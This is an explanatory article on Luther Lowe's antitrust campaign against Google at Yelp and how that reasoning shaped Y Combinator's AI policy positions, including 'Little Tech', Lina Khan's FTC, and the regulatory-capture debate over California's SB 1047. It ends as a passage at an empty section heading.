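# Luther Lowe's antitrust view of AI policy: regulatory capture, Big Tech and startup competition

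## Lowe's campaign against Google at Yelp, 2011–2023

Luther Lowe, an American public policy executive, led Yelp's campaign against Google for more than a decade. Yelp is a website and app for reviews of local businesses. In October 2023 he became head of public policy at Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence policy. He and Y Combinator have warned that AI safety rules can protect the largest firms.

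Lowe's reasoning comes from antitrust law, which prohibits monopolisation and other conduct that restricts competition. A gatekeeper is a company whose platform other businesses must use to reach customers. Self-preferencing occurs when a company favours its own products over rivals' on its platform. Interoperability is the ability of rival products to work and exchange data with a platform. Yelp's business is vertical search, which covers one kind of information, such as local businesses or travel, while Google's general search covers the whole web. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that others can download, run and modify it. "Big Tech" means the few largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Apple, Amazon,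 Meta and Microsoft.

Lowe was paid staff on more than a dozen Democratic campaigns and an aide to the retired general Wesley Clark before he joined Yelp in 2008, according to *Luther Lowe*, a University of Utah conference biography. He started in sales and became the company's first director of government affairs in 2011. In *Google’s most tenacious pest*, a Washington Examiner profile from late 2019, he called himself a former "huge Google fanboy".

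Google and Yelp began as partners. In The Intercept's *Want to Know About Google’s Anti-Competitive Behavior?* in October 2020, Lowe said that from 2005 Google showed snippets of Yelp's reviews in a box above its local results and sent Yelp traffic in return. In 2007 Google added a button for writing reviews on Google, and Yelp let the licence for its reviews lapse. Google tried to buy Yelp in 2009. When that failed, Lowe said, Google copied Yelp's reviews into its own local service without a link or credit, and told Yelp that it could always remove itself from Google's index, which supplied about 80% of Yelp's visitors.

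In July 2011 Yelp described all this at a conference of state attorneys general, with Google's lobbyists in the room. Lowe recalled that a Google executive phoned Yelp's chief executive the next day to say the copying would stop. Lowe concluded that antitrust, which he called "the A-word", was "like the only thing that Google respects".

### The 2020 testimony

Lowe (2020), in *Self-Preferencing by Dominant Internet Platforms*, set out the full argument for the Senate's antitrust subcommittee on March 10, 2020. He begins with Google's early years, when he approved of the search engine as a "turnstile" that people passed through on the way to other sites. Google's co-founder Larry Page said in 2004 that the company wanted to get people "out of Google and to the right place as fast as possible". New sites, including Yelp, could count on Google to send them an audience if their content was good.

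Vertical search then gave Google a reason to change. A person who types "dentistry" into a general search engine may want a history of the profession or a dental school. A person who searches Yelp for a dentist in a particular city wants a dentist, and Yelp can gather detailed information for that one purpose. If enough people went straight to Yelp for restaurants and to another site for flights, Google would lose those searches and the advertising that came with them. In Lowe's telling, this change of habit was the danger to Google, not a better general search engine. He quoted a Google executive's list of the consequences of failing in verticals, which began with "loss of traffic from google.com". The quotation came from a staff memo of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. *The Wall Street Journal* published the memo in 2015.

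Google responded from May 2007 by making liberal use of "OneBoxes", visually distinct answer boxes at or near the top of the results page. It then filled the most important ones exclusively with its own content. For local searches, that meant a map, a few businesses and star ratings from Google's own users. According to the staff memo, which Lowe drew on, Google watched its ordinary results for sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor. When one of them ranked high, Google took this as a sign that the user wanted something local and placed its own box above the ordinary results, which pushed the rival down the page.

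Lowe said that this produced at least a billion "degraded" results a week in the United States. He got that number by multiplying estimates of Google's total searches, the American share of them and the share that are local, so he counted every local search as degraded. The number therefore measures the size of the market and is weak evidence of harm.

Much of the legal case depends on whether Google's decisions are judged together or separately. Google usually defended the boxes as an improvement to the product. Lowe answered that Google had made separate decisions to introduce the boxes, to place them above every other link, and to keep rivals' results out of them, and that each needed its own justification. The convenience of a quick answer excuses all three decisions if they are judged together, but on its own it explains only why a box exists and perhaps why it sits at the top, not why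 only Google's reviews may appear inside. Lowe readily granted that a box showing 4 to someone who types "2+2" is an improvement. He argued that choosing a child's doctor is different because the quality of the answer depends on whose reviews the user sees.

To show that an open box was also practical, Lowe pointed to Focus on the User, a browser tool commissioned by consumer groups and local search companies. It refilled Google's local box with the top results from Google's ordinary ranking. Lowe said that if outsiders could do that with a browser add-on, Google's engineers could do it easily.

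Lowe compared Google's conduct with Microsoft's. In *United States v. Microsoft*, the courts held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by undermining rival web browsers, which were not operating systems but threatened to make the operating system matter less. Lowe argued that vertical search posed a similar threat to Google, which attacked vertical search companies partly to win their market and partly to protect general search. He added that the Microsoft case had given the young Google room to grow. The parallel holds only to the extent that vertical search endangered general search. Yelp could never have replaced Google for most queries, but the executive's list shows that people inside Google worried about losing some of them.

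### The experiment behind the 40% figure

Google search is free, so Lowe could not point to higher prices. He told The Intercept that a loss of quality can take the place of a price increase in an antitrust case. His main evidence of such a loss was an experiment by Michael Luca of Harvard Business School and Tim Wu of Columbia Law School, released in June 2015. Wu was a notable recruit because, as Fortune (2015) reported, he had been a Google fellow and an FTC adviser, and had earlier declined to call some of Google's behaviour anticompetitive.

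The researchers showed 2,690 web users pages of results for local queries such as "pediatricians NYC". One group saw Google's usual page, with Google's own listings in the box. For the other group, according to Business Insider's *Google manipulates search results and hurts users in the process*, a browser plug-in replaced the box with the top ordinary results. Because the content changed but the prominent position did not, the design tested the decision that Lowe objected to most. MediaPost's *Yelp Study Criticizes Google For 'Degrading' Search Results, Harming Consumers* gave the click rates as 32% for Google's version and 47% for the alternative. Business Insider put the relative increase at 45%. Lowe used a lower figure in the Senate, "approximately 40%".

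Yelp paid for the study and, according to InformationWeek's *Google Says Yelp-Backed Study Is Flawed*, supplied the data. Wright (2017), in *Dissecting Professor Wu and Yelp's Local Search Study*, counted three Yelp employees among the co-authors. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), in *A Critical Assessment of the Latest Charge of Google’s Anticompetitive Bias*, described Luca as a Yelp consultant. Lowe told the senators the two professors' universities but mentioned none of these ties to Yelp.

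The result may still be right despite Yelp's role. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who doubted that anyone could require search engines to be neutral, told MediaPost that the study was "well done" and made a focused point about consumer harm. Google replied that it covered "just a handful of cherry-picked queries". Danny Sullivan, who edited a trade publication on search, told Vice that few people click on such listings, so a large relative increase might mean little. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of engagement. Someone who finds a phone number in Google's box has no need to click, and the experiment would record that satisfied person as less engaged.

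Lowe also told the subcommittee about a peer-reviewed follow-up, Kim and Luca's *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying* (2019), which examined Google's decision to tie its reviews to its search engine. *Local Search Quality* (2019), a reply published the same year, called the experimental set-up fundamentally flawed. It also disputed the history, saying that Google left out Yelp's reviews after Yelp itself sent a cease-and-desist notice. In 2022, Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart continued the dispute in a paper also titled *Local Search Quality*, in the journal that had published Kim and Luca. Curto Millet worked for Google, so by then both sides included a researcher with a stake in the dispute.

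The point about the notice is fair, and it fits Lowe's own account of 2011. But Yelp had objected to copying without links or credit, and the open box in the experiment drew on the ordinary results, which link to their sources. A company can consistently refuse that kind of copying and still ask for a box that links to its sources.

PPC Land reported on a 2026 field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen with 1,065 desktop users of Google's Chrome browser. When Google showed an AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the results, clicks on ordinary links to other sites fell by 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket that they found no measurable improvement in how users rated the search. The experiment supports Lowe's general suspicion of answer boxes that keep people on Google, but it does not test whether Yelp's reviews are better than Google's.

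### Google's defence and the FTC's decision

Google had won the US dispute over its boxes before Luca and Wu ran their test. The FTC closed its search inquiry on January 3, 2013. Google explained the outcome in *The Federal Trade Commission closes its antitrust review*, saying that people once had to click through ten blue links one by one, but that a search for the weather in San Francisco now showed the weather directly.

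The commissioners largely agreed. In the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013), they considered whether Google had changed its results mainly to exclude competitors or to improve the product. Their staff had reviewed more than nine million pages of documents and analysed how users clicked. The commissioners concluded that Google had acted mainly to improve quality and that any damage to rivals was incidental. They noted that Google tested the effect of its own content and moved it down when a high position made the results worse, and that competing search engines had adopted similar designs. They accepted that some changes had cut traffic to shopping-comparison sites substantially, but they did not want to second-guess a company's product design decisions when the company had plausible reasons for them, supported by ample evidence. They voted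 unanimously to close the investigation.

Yelp got two concessions from Google. Three commissioners recorded "strong concerns" about Google copying rivals' content, and Google promised to stop. Google also agreed to let websites withdraw material such as reviews from its specialised pages without leaving Google Search, which removed the all-or-nothing choice Lowe had complained about.

Lowe told the Senate that the closure had "not aged well". He relied on the leaked staff memo, though it helps him less than it first appears. After the leak, *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen* said that the decision on search had followed the recommendations of the agency's competition bureau, economics bureau and general counsel. Lowe has a better reply in the distinction he draws between types of conduct. The commissioners weighed the prominent display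 of Google's content and the demotion of rivals, but did not ask separately whether users gained anything from a box that only Google could fill.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

In 2020 Lowe maintained that existing law already made Google's conduct illegal. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators after the hearing, Lowe (2020) also supported a bill that would shift the burden of proof to platforms, requiring them to show that their conduct was not exclusionary.

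The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, came closer to the ban Yelp needed on self-preferencing by the largest platforms. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the 2022 version would have applied to platforms with at least either 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, and more than $550 billion in annual American sales or market value. A House committee approved a similar bill 24 to 20 in 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Senate's version 16 to 6 in January 2022.

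The bill never reached the Senate floor. That summer Klobuchar said there would be no vote before the August recess because Democrats had put the Inflation Reduction Act, a tax and spending bill, first (The Washington Times, 2022). Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) found that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they tried to stop the bill. The American Prospect (2023), which put industry lobbying at $277 million, blamed the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for delaying the bill until time ran out, even though its backers believed they had the votes. Don't Break What Works (2022), a campaign on a technology trade association's website, said they never had the 60 votes they needed because senators of both parties worried about privacy, security and content moderation.

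The record can't settle whether money decided the bill's fate, because there was no floor vote. The lobbying shows only how much the companies disliked the bill. At least some of the doubts about it were real, since Senator Ted Cruz voiced concerns even as he voted for it in committee. The committee did not take up a 2023 version.

Grassley and Klobuchar introduced their bill again in June 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* listed Yelp and Y Combinator as supporters. Y Combinator's quoted endorsement came from its chief executive, Garry Tan, not from Lowe. NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that the act could expose maps in search results to legal challenge. As in the earlier dispute over the boxes, this objection depends on treating the box as a single product that the law must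 either allow or forbid.

### What Lowe carried into AI

By the time he left Yelp, Lowe had come to judge technology markets by who controlled access to customers. When Senator Cory Booker asked in 2020 whether anyone could successfully build a company like Yelp today, Lowe wrote "No", because Google handled nearly all smartphone searches and kept most of the local ones for itself. He thought Google's payments to be the default search engine did more to secure its position than its data did, a view close to the case the Justice Department brought that October. On AI, he wrote that many people argued startups were at a disadvantage because larger companies held the training data, but that it was hard to say much with certainty.

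Lowe also treated the interests of Google's smaller rivals as those of consumers. He insisted that the main victim of Google's conduct was the American public, not any company, yet the remedy he sought would have sent traffic to Yelp. The experiment is some evidence that the two interests coincided here. They do not always coincide, which is why the FTC distinguished between harm to competitors and harm to competition.

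Lowe distrusted policy arguments that large firms paid for, even when he agreed with them. He and Google both defended Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But he told The Intercept that too many of the law's defenders took money from Big Tech and that people did not trust them. He said the other complaints about the platforms would go away if Congress enforced competition first. In the meantime, he wanted consumer groups and small companies to form their own coalition, which could say "we hate them too!" of the large companies while defending the law.

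## Y Combinator, Lina Khan and "Little Tech", 2023–2024

Lowe came to Y Combinator through the campaign for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. In November 2022, with the bill stalled in the Senate, Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, went to the White House with a small group of startup executives and investors to push for a vote before the new Congress arrived. Garry Tan, who was about to take over Y Combinator, went too. He said afterwards, in Bloomberg's *Yelp CEO and Tech Execs Lobby White House to Urge Antitrust Push* (2022), that a senior official believed there were 60 votes for the bill and for a companion measure on app stores. Lowe spent time with Tan on a trip to Capitol Hill that month and stayed in touch, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*. He joined Y Combinator in October 2023.

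Y Combinator, which Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston started in 2005, is an accelerator that invests in startups and coaches their founders. According to TechCrunch, Lowe told an audience in June 2024 that founders give up roughly 10% of their company for $500,000 and about 12 weeks of mentoring in San Francisco. In the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), Tan said that the latest batch had taken 260 companies from 27,000 applications, and that 5% to 10% of Y Combinator's companies end up worth a billion dollars or more. Airbnb, Stripe and DoorDash are among them. Tan also called OpenAI a Y Combinator spin-out and noted that Sam Altman had once held Tan's job, so the accelerator's connections in AI extend beyond small companies.

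Lowe told Axios that he would work for startups and for Y Combinator itself, probably on AI and access to talent and markets. More than half of the companies in Y Combinator's latest batch said they worked on AI or something related. He described his job as the first to represent "the authentic voice of the startups" and said that some Washington groups that claimed to do so were "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support, but declined to name them. In 2020 he had made a similar complaint about the paid defenders of Section 230.

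Some of Lowe's work was ordinary lobbying help for individual companies. A bill hostile to the startup UpCodes failed on the floor of the House of Representatives, and the company's chief executive said in Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* that the bill would have passed without Lowe's help.

### What "Little Tech" meant

Bloomberg credited Tan with popularising the phrase "little tech". In Y Combinator's *Standing Up For Startups*, a 2024 video of Tan and Lowe in Washington, one of the two recalled first hearing it at a White House meeting with Tim Wu. Wu had co-written the Yelp-funded search experiment and was by then advising President Biden on antitrust. This may have been the November 2022 meeting, which Wu attended. If so, the term came out of the campaign against self-preferencing, before Lowe worked for Y Combinator and well before it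 was used mainly about AI safety bills.

Tan and Lowe used "Little Tech" to mean "emergent tech", companies that might one day reach a billion people but had no voice in Washington, where politicians heard about technology mostly from its largest firms. They did not mean that companies should stay small. They also liked the phrase as positioning, because so many people in Washington were angry with Big Tech. They conceded that Little Tech and Big Tech sometimes want the same thing, citing skilled immigration, on which startups and Microsoft largely agree.

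Gary Shapiro, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade body, said in January 2025 that the two camps "agree on everything" outside some extremely narrow areas. *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, the Gazetteer SF article that quoted him, also reports the view of Charles Hudson, an early-stage investor. Hudson thought the split was real and fairly new, because the largest companies now control so much of the route by which technology products reach the public. His reasoning is close to Lowe's argument about Google and Yelp, and it explains why the camps disagree most clearly over platform rules.

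### The June 2024 programme

In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) described what he and Y Combinator had asked of officials and members of both parties. He wanted lawmakers to favour open-source AI models, to force the largest firms to make their products interoperable and stop self-preferencing, and to keep supporting a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival or starting one. He also raised skilled immigration at the meetings.

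The demands on platforms dated from Lowe's years at Yelp. Tan cited the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as a model. He wrote that Big Tech lobbying killed it in 2021, but that date cannot be right, since he was at the White House lobbying for the bill in November 2022. Lowe still put these demands first, saying at a June 2024 event covered by TechCrunch, "We really need to get the competition policy sorted out first". He praised the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses, as an imperfect attempt to do this. His example was now Apple, whose software updates regularly copy products that small companies already sell.

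Noncompetes were a new topic, and they matter less to Y Combinator's own companies than the programme suggests. The FTC had just banned them nationwide, and the ban already faced a court challenge. But Tan and Lowe said that California has a de facto ban, and Y Combinator asks its founders to move to San Francisco. The national rule would mainly help startups outside California and those that hire from other states.

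Open-source AI was the larger addition. In 2020 Lowe had been reluctant to say whether training data gave big companies a lasting advantage. By 2024 Tan was arguing that closed models would concentrate power as closed platforms had. He told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that he had "nightmares" about a few dominant models collecting rent from everyone who built on them. His example of a closed platform was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. It had barely improved in two years of rapid progress in language models, because nobody outside Apple could replace it.

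At the same event, on May 22, Tan said that AI regulation was "likely necessary", that AI probably carried risks of bioterror and cyberattack, and that large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were probably on the right track. But he objected to some of the bills then before California's legislature, and more broadly to rules that were aimed at a "sci-fi concern" and might leave only a few companies able to build models.

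Twelve days later Tan wrote more bluntly that worries about bad actors using open-source technology had "so far proven to be overblown". He offered no evidence. Even if he was right about the models of early 2024, their record is weak evidence about more capable ones, and developers cannot recall weights they have published.

### Khan's three appearances

The FTC closed its inquiry into Google's search results in 2013, under a very different chair from Lina Khan. Khan made her name with a 2017 academic article on Amazon's anticompetitive practices and became chair in 2021. She spoke at three Y Combinator events in less than nine months.

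Khan first spoke with Tan on stage at Y Combinator's San Francisco office on November 3, 2023, during her first trip to Silicon Valley as FTC chair. Y Combinator introduced the recording in *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023). According to the Reuters reporters Hu and Bensinger, Khan thought it reasonable to worry that a handful of companies already controlled the "critical inputs" to AI, and said the FTC was looking at every layer, from graphics chips and cloud computing to data. The evening before, she had told another audience that the agency's goals were "entirely aligned with innovators and entrepreneurs".

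The second event was RemedyFest, a conference that Y Combinator and the investment firm Bloomberg Beta held in Washington on February 27, 2024. Khan's speech there, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), made many of the same arguments as Lowe's Senate testimony. She said that startups reach customers through gatekeepers that can charge high fees, hide an app from users, or copy its idea and promote their own version. Like Lowe, she cited the Microsoft case as an example of enforcement that left room for the young Google. She also cited a 1956 settlement that left AT&T intact but made it license its existing patents for free. Young and small companies then built on its inventions. For AI, she wanted to stop powerful firms from taking control of chips and cloud computing and using them to impose coercive terms.

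Senator Elizabeth Warren gave the keynote that day. According to her office's *In Keynote Speech, Warren Urges Stronger Antitrust Enforcement* (2024), she warned that Big Tech was escaping accountability by claiming that AI was too complex to regulate. This complicates the argument Tan would make in May, because Warren saw the largest firms resisting AI rules, while he feared rules that would suit them. Both can be right about different rules, but then the argument has to be made separately for each bill.

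Khan's speech at Y Combinator on July 25, 2024 was the fullest statement of what she and the accelerator had in common. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, thanked Tan as "a fierce advocate for little tech companies" and explained how a few firms could come to control AI. Building a large general-purpose model takes skilled engineers, expensive computing power and a lot of data, and the biggest technology companies have a head start in all three. She said that "if you control the raw materials, you can control the market" because smaller companies without the infrastructure cannot compete.

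Open-weight models lower that barrier because a startup can begin with a model that someone else has already trained. It can spend its money on a product, and its investors can fund new uses instead of another round of training. It is also less exposed to sudden price increases by the owner of a closed model. Khan went further and said that open weights could free startups from "cloud gatekeepers". This part of the argument is weaker. A startup can move an open model between cloud providers, which helps it bargain, but it still needs chips to run the model, and most startups will rent them from the same few companies.

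Khan also gave three warnings. A company may release open models to attract developers and then close them once it dominates the market. She compared this with Facebook, which let outside developers connect their apps to it and later, according to an FTC lawsuit, cut off apps that challenged it. A licence can also forbid people from using a model in ways that would make them real competitors, even though anyone can download the weights. And criminals can misuse open models, for example to clone voices for fraud or to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. She said of this misuse, "This isn't speculation". Tan had called such worries overblown seven weeks earlier.

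In the text of her speech, Khan does not mention SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that founders criticised at the same event, or say that safety rules serve incumbents. She objects to the conduct of private companies, and her remedies are merger enforcement, limits on how firms collect data, an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and the noncompete ban. Her support for open-weight models was useful to Y Combinator in the dispute over the bill, but the speech is not evidence that she shared Y Combinator's view of AI safety regulation.

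### Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech Agenda"

Twenty days before that speech, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published its own manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called Little Tech "our term for tech startups", although Tan had been using it in Washington for weeks. They wrote that bad government policies were now the greatest threat to startups, and that they would support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, whatever their party.

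"The Little Tech Agenda" describes regulatory capture as a process in which dominant companies start as startups, then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that new companies cannot cope with. Khan had used nearly the same image at RemedyFest, but for platforms that become dominant and then shut out rivals through monopolistic tactics. Her remedy is more antitrust enforcement, while the agenda mostly seeks less regulation and asks for neither interoperability nor a ban on self-preferencing. Tan believed both versions, which is why Y Combinator could host Khan and also campaign against a safety bill.

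The two investment firms differed most openly over the FTC. Tan invited Khan to speak and welcomed her noncompete rule. Andreessen and Horowitz did not name her but complained that regulators were "punitively blocking" big companies from buying startups. The firms were closer on AI. Andreessen and Horowitz accused agencies of preparing to hobble the industry, and their firm, usually called a16z, has since argued that policy should cover how people use AI but not how developers build it. It also published AI policy ideas jointly with Microsoft, one of the incumbents that Little Tech is supposed to differ from.

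a16z was open to some parts of antitrust. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), it asked the antitrust agencies for clear guidance on when companies may collaborate, with safe harbours that depend partly on market power. It said legal uncertainty hurt startups most, because they cannot afford a separate analysis of every deal.

Advocates of "Little Tech" also split over the 2024 presidential election. Bloomberg reported that Tan backed Kamala Harris, as did Lowe in a personal capacity, while Marc Andreessen called Donald Trump the best candidate "for little tech". Academics have since used the term for a programme of government action. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Outlines Bipartisan Policy Agenda to Empower “Little Tech”* describes measures to reduce Big Tech's dominance.

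### The dispute over acquisitions

Startup investors make money when a company goes public or a larger company buys it. Sales are far more common, accounting for about 90% of these exits according to NetChoice, the industry group that opposed the self-preferencing bill. Google, Meta and Amazon have been regular buyers, so an investor who wants tougher antitrust enforcement against them may be risking some of its own profits. Lowe acknowledged the problem when he took the job, telling Axios that many venture capitalists "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them".

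Khan thought that investors exaggerated the danger. In a June 2024 TechCrunch interview, *FTC Chair Lina Khan on startups, scaling, and “innovations in potential lawbreaking”*, she said that companies report up to 3,000 mergers a year and that the government takes a second look at about 2% of them, or around 60. The law stops only mergers that would strengthen a monopoly or let a dominant firm remove a future competitor. But the 2% figure excludes deals that companies abandoned before reporting them, and Khan also welcomed signs of deterrence. Lawyers and dealmakers had told her that antitrust risk, once an afterthought, now came up at the start.

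Some groups that speak for startups sided against Khan. Engine's *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules* objected to the longer merger form that took effect in February 2025, which the FTC estimated would add an average of 68 hours of work to each filing. Engine argued that the extra work would discourage buyers from making smaller deals.

In *Was Lina Khan to blame for the Tech M&A slowdown?*, Economic Populist (2025) blamed investors rather than Khan. The newsletter argued that they had pushed up startups' valuations while interest rates were near zero, and that buyers would not pay those prices once rates rose. It added that January 2025 was the worst January for mergers in a decade. One month proves little about Khan, who was only just leaving office, but the explanation about prices is plausible and would have held under any FTC chair.

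David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, sharply criticized the Little Tech campaign. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) wrote that Andreessen Horowitz opposed Big Tech only where it competed with the firm's own investments, and was happy for Big Tech to buy those companies "because that's a liquidity event", a chance for investors to cash out. He thought Khan was the main reason so much of Silicon Valley had turned to Trump. In April 2025 he made a similar charge against Tan. "This is not really about competition", he told Gazetteer SF, but about making sure that venture capitalists get the exits they want.

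Karpf's case is strong against Andreessen Horowitz, which explicitly complains about blocked acquisitions in its agenda, but weaker against Tan. The example Karpf gave Gazetteer SF came from the Andreessen Horowitz document, and Tan had spent years asking for laws that Google and Apple were spending heavily to defeat. An investor who cared only about selling companies to them would probably not have done that.

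Lowe answered that competition makes for better sales. He told Bloomberg that a founder should have "four or five willing acquirers" instead of one offer and "a gun to your head". Tan had said much the same on X the year before, and Khan told TechCrunch that six, seven or eight suitors were better than one or two. One of Tan's examples supports the argument. Casetext, a Y Combinator company that was among the first to get access to GPT-4, sold for about $600 million to Thomson Reuters, which is not a Big Tech firm.

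Lowe's answer works better for startups in general than for any one of them. If enforcement keeps more large companies in the market, future founders will have more buyers to choose from. But a founder whose only offer today is from Google gains nothing if the FTC blocks it, and may run out of money before other buyers appear. Lowe also accepts part of Karpf's premise, since he defends antitrust partly as a way to get investors a better price.

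Y Combinator's formal demands mostly avoided the conflict. The June 2024 programme would regulate how platforms treat the companies that depend on them and does not mention acquisitions. In a later essay, *The New Octopus*, Tan argued that some of the worst harm involves no merger, as when a platform denies a startup access or investors never fund it. An investor can want rules against that and still hope to sell its companies to Google. Khan's policy was harder on investors because she also tried to stop dominant firms from buying young rivals.

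## The regulatory capture argument and California's SB 1047, 2024

Y Combinator's first major fight over AI regulation was with Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator for its San Francisco district. In February 2024, Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 to require developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release. Opponents said the bill would hurt startups, and some said it would protect the companies it regulated.

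### How a safety rule can help large firms

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few large firms with a lot to gain also find it easier to organise than millions of consumers who each lose a little. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines AI companies' influence on policy as a case of regulatory capture.

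A company may even gain from a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. If a rule costs the rivals more, they have to charge more or produce less, and the firm may win enough business to more than cover its own added cost. This effect is clearest with fixed costs, which are a heavier burden on a small company.

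A hypothetical rule that costs every AI developer $1 million a year would take up 20% of a startup's $5 million budget, but only 0.01% of a large company's $10 billion budget. As a share of budget, the startup's burden would be 2,000 times heavier.

This arithmetic shows what a rule might do, but not who wanted it. Legislators can write a rule that favours large firms without being lobbied, and large firms can lobby for a rule that fails to help them. In September 2023, the investor Bill Gurley got a conference audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Fortune, 2023). His slogan covered both the effects of regulation and the lobbying for it, but the evidence on SB 1047 is quite different for each.

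### Whom the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models that both took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), but only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

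Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

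The startup in the example would pay nothing, since its budget is a twentieth of the cost threshold. A developer just above the threshold would add $1 million to a training bill of more than $100 million, or less than 1%. The main penalties also scaled with the cost of the computing power used in training, up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, no existing model had reached the $100 million mark when the Assembly voted in August.

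Andreessen Horowitz disputed this in an August 2 letter to Wiener, arguing that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it (a16z, 2024). It cited the many startups, including several of its own, that had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, not to a company's total funding. A startup that spent that much on one model would be covered and might be a real challenger to Google, but $1 million in compliance costs could not ruin it.

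### What startups could still lose

The bill would have placed no direct obligations on most startups, so the argument that it would hurt them had to rest on indirect effects. The most serious was that large developers might publish fewer open-weight models. The bill would have required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model and certain modified copies, called derivatives, from causing critical harm. But a developer can't control what other people do with a model's weights after publishing them.

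The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised this problem in June in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), even though it strongly supported the bill. The bill then held the original developer responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with almost a third of the computing power used to train it. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under all fine-tuning below that threshold. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer.

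A cautious developer might respond by keeping its weights private. Startups would then lose a free model even though the bill never applied to them. Meta made this argument about its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

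The final bill reduced this risk but did not remove it, and nobody can say how many releases it would have prevented. It required reasonable care instead of the "reasonable assurance" in the June version, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. But its definition of a derivative, read literally, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This left unclear how far a developer was responsible for the cheap fine-tuning that most people do.

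The argument about fine-tuning duties was weaker. Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August, but a startup would have struggled to reach the computing threshold even without it. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million. a16z counted at least three existing models above that threshold, but it included all the computing power used to train them, and none was a fine-tuned version of a covered model. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill put the duties on whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold.

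Critics also feared that officials would change the thresholds. "They could move the threshold up or down", Daniel Jeffries, who ran a small AI company, told Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million, apart from adjustments for inflation. Falling computing prices would therefore not have brought cheap models closer to regulation. The coalition complained in its letter that a company could train a model above the threshold and be regulated permanently, while a competitor that trained a similar model for less six months later avoided regulation. That would be unfair to the first company, but it would help latecomers compete with incumbents, which is the opposite of regulatory capture.

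The bill's vague terms gave the capture argument better support. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices. The leading labs would have written most of those protocols, so their practices could have become the standard for a new competitor. But the comparison was only one of several factors, and the new competitor would still have been a company that had spent more than $100 million on a model.

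Other parts of the bill would have helped smaller companies. It provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give startups and researchers cheaper access to computing power, if the legislature funded it. The June version also would have required developers who sold access to covered models, and companies that ran large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices. It would have banned them from unlawful discrimination and "noncompetitive activity" over price or access. These rules were close to what Lowe had wanted from Google for years, but the final bill did not impose them on developers or cluster operators.

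### The founders' letter

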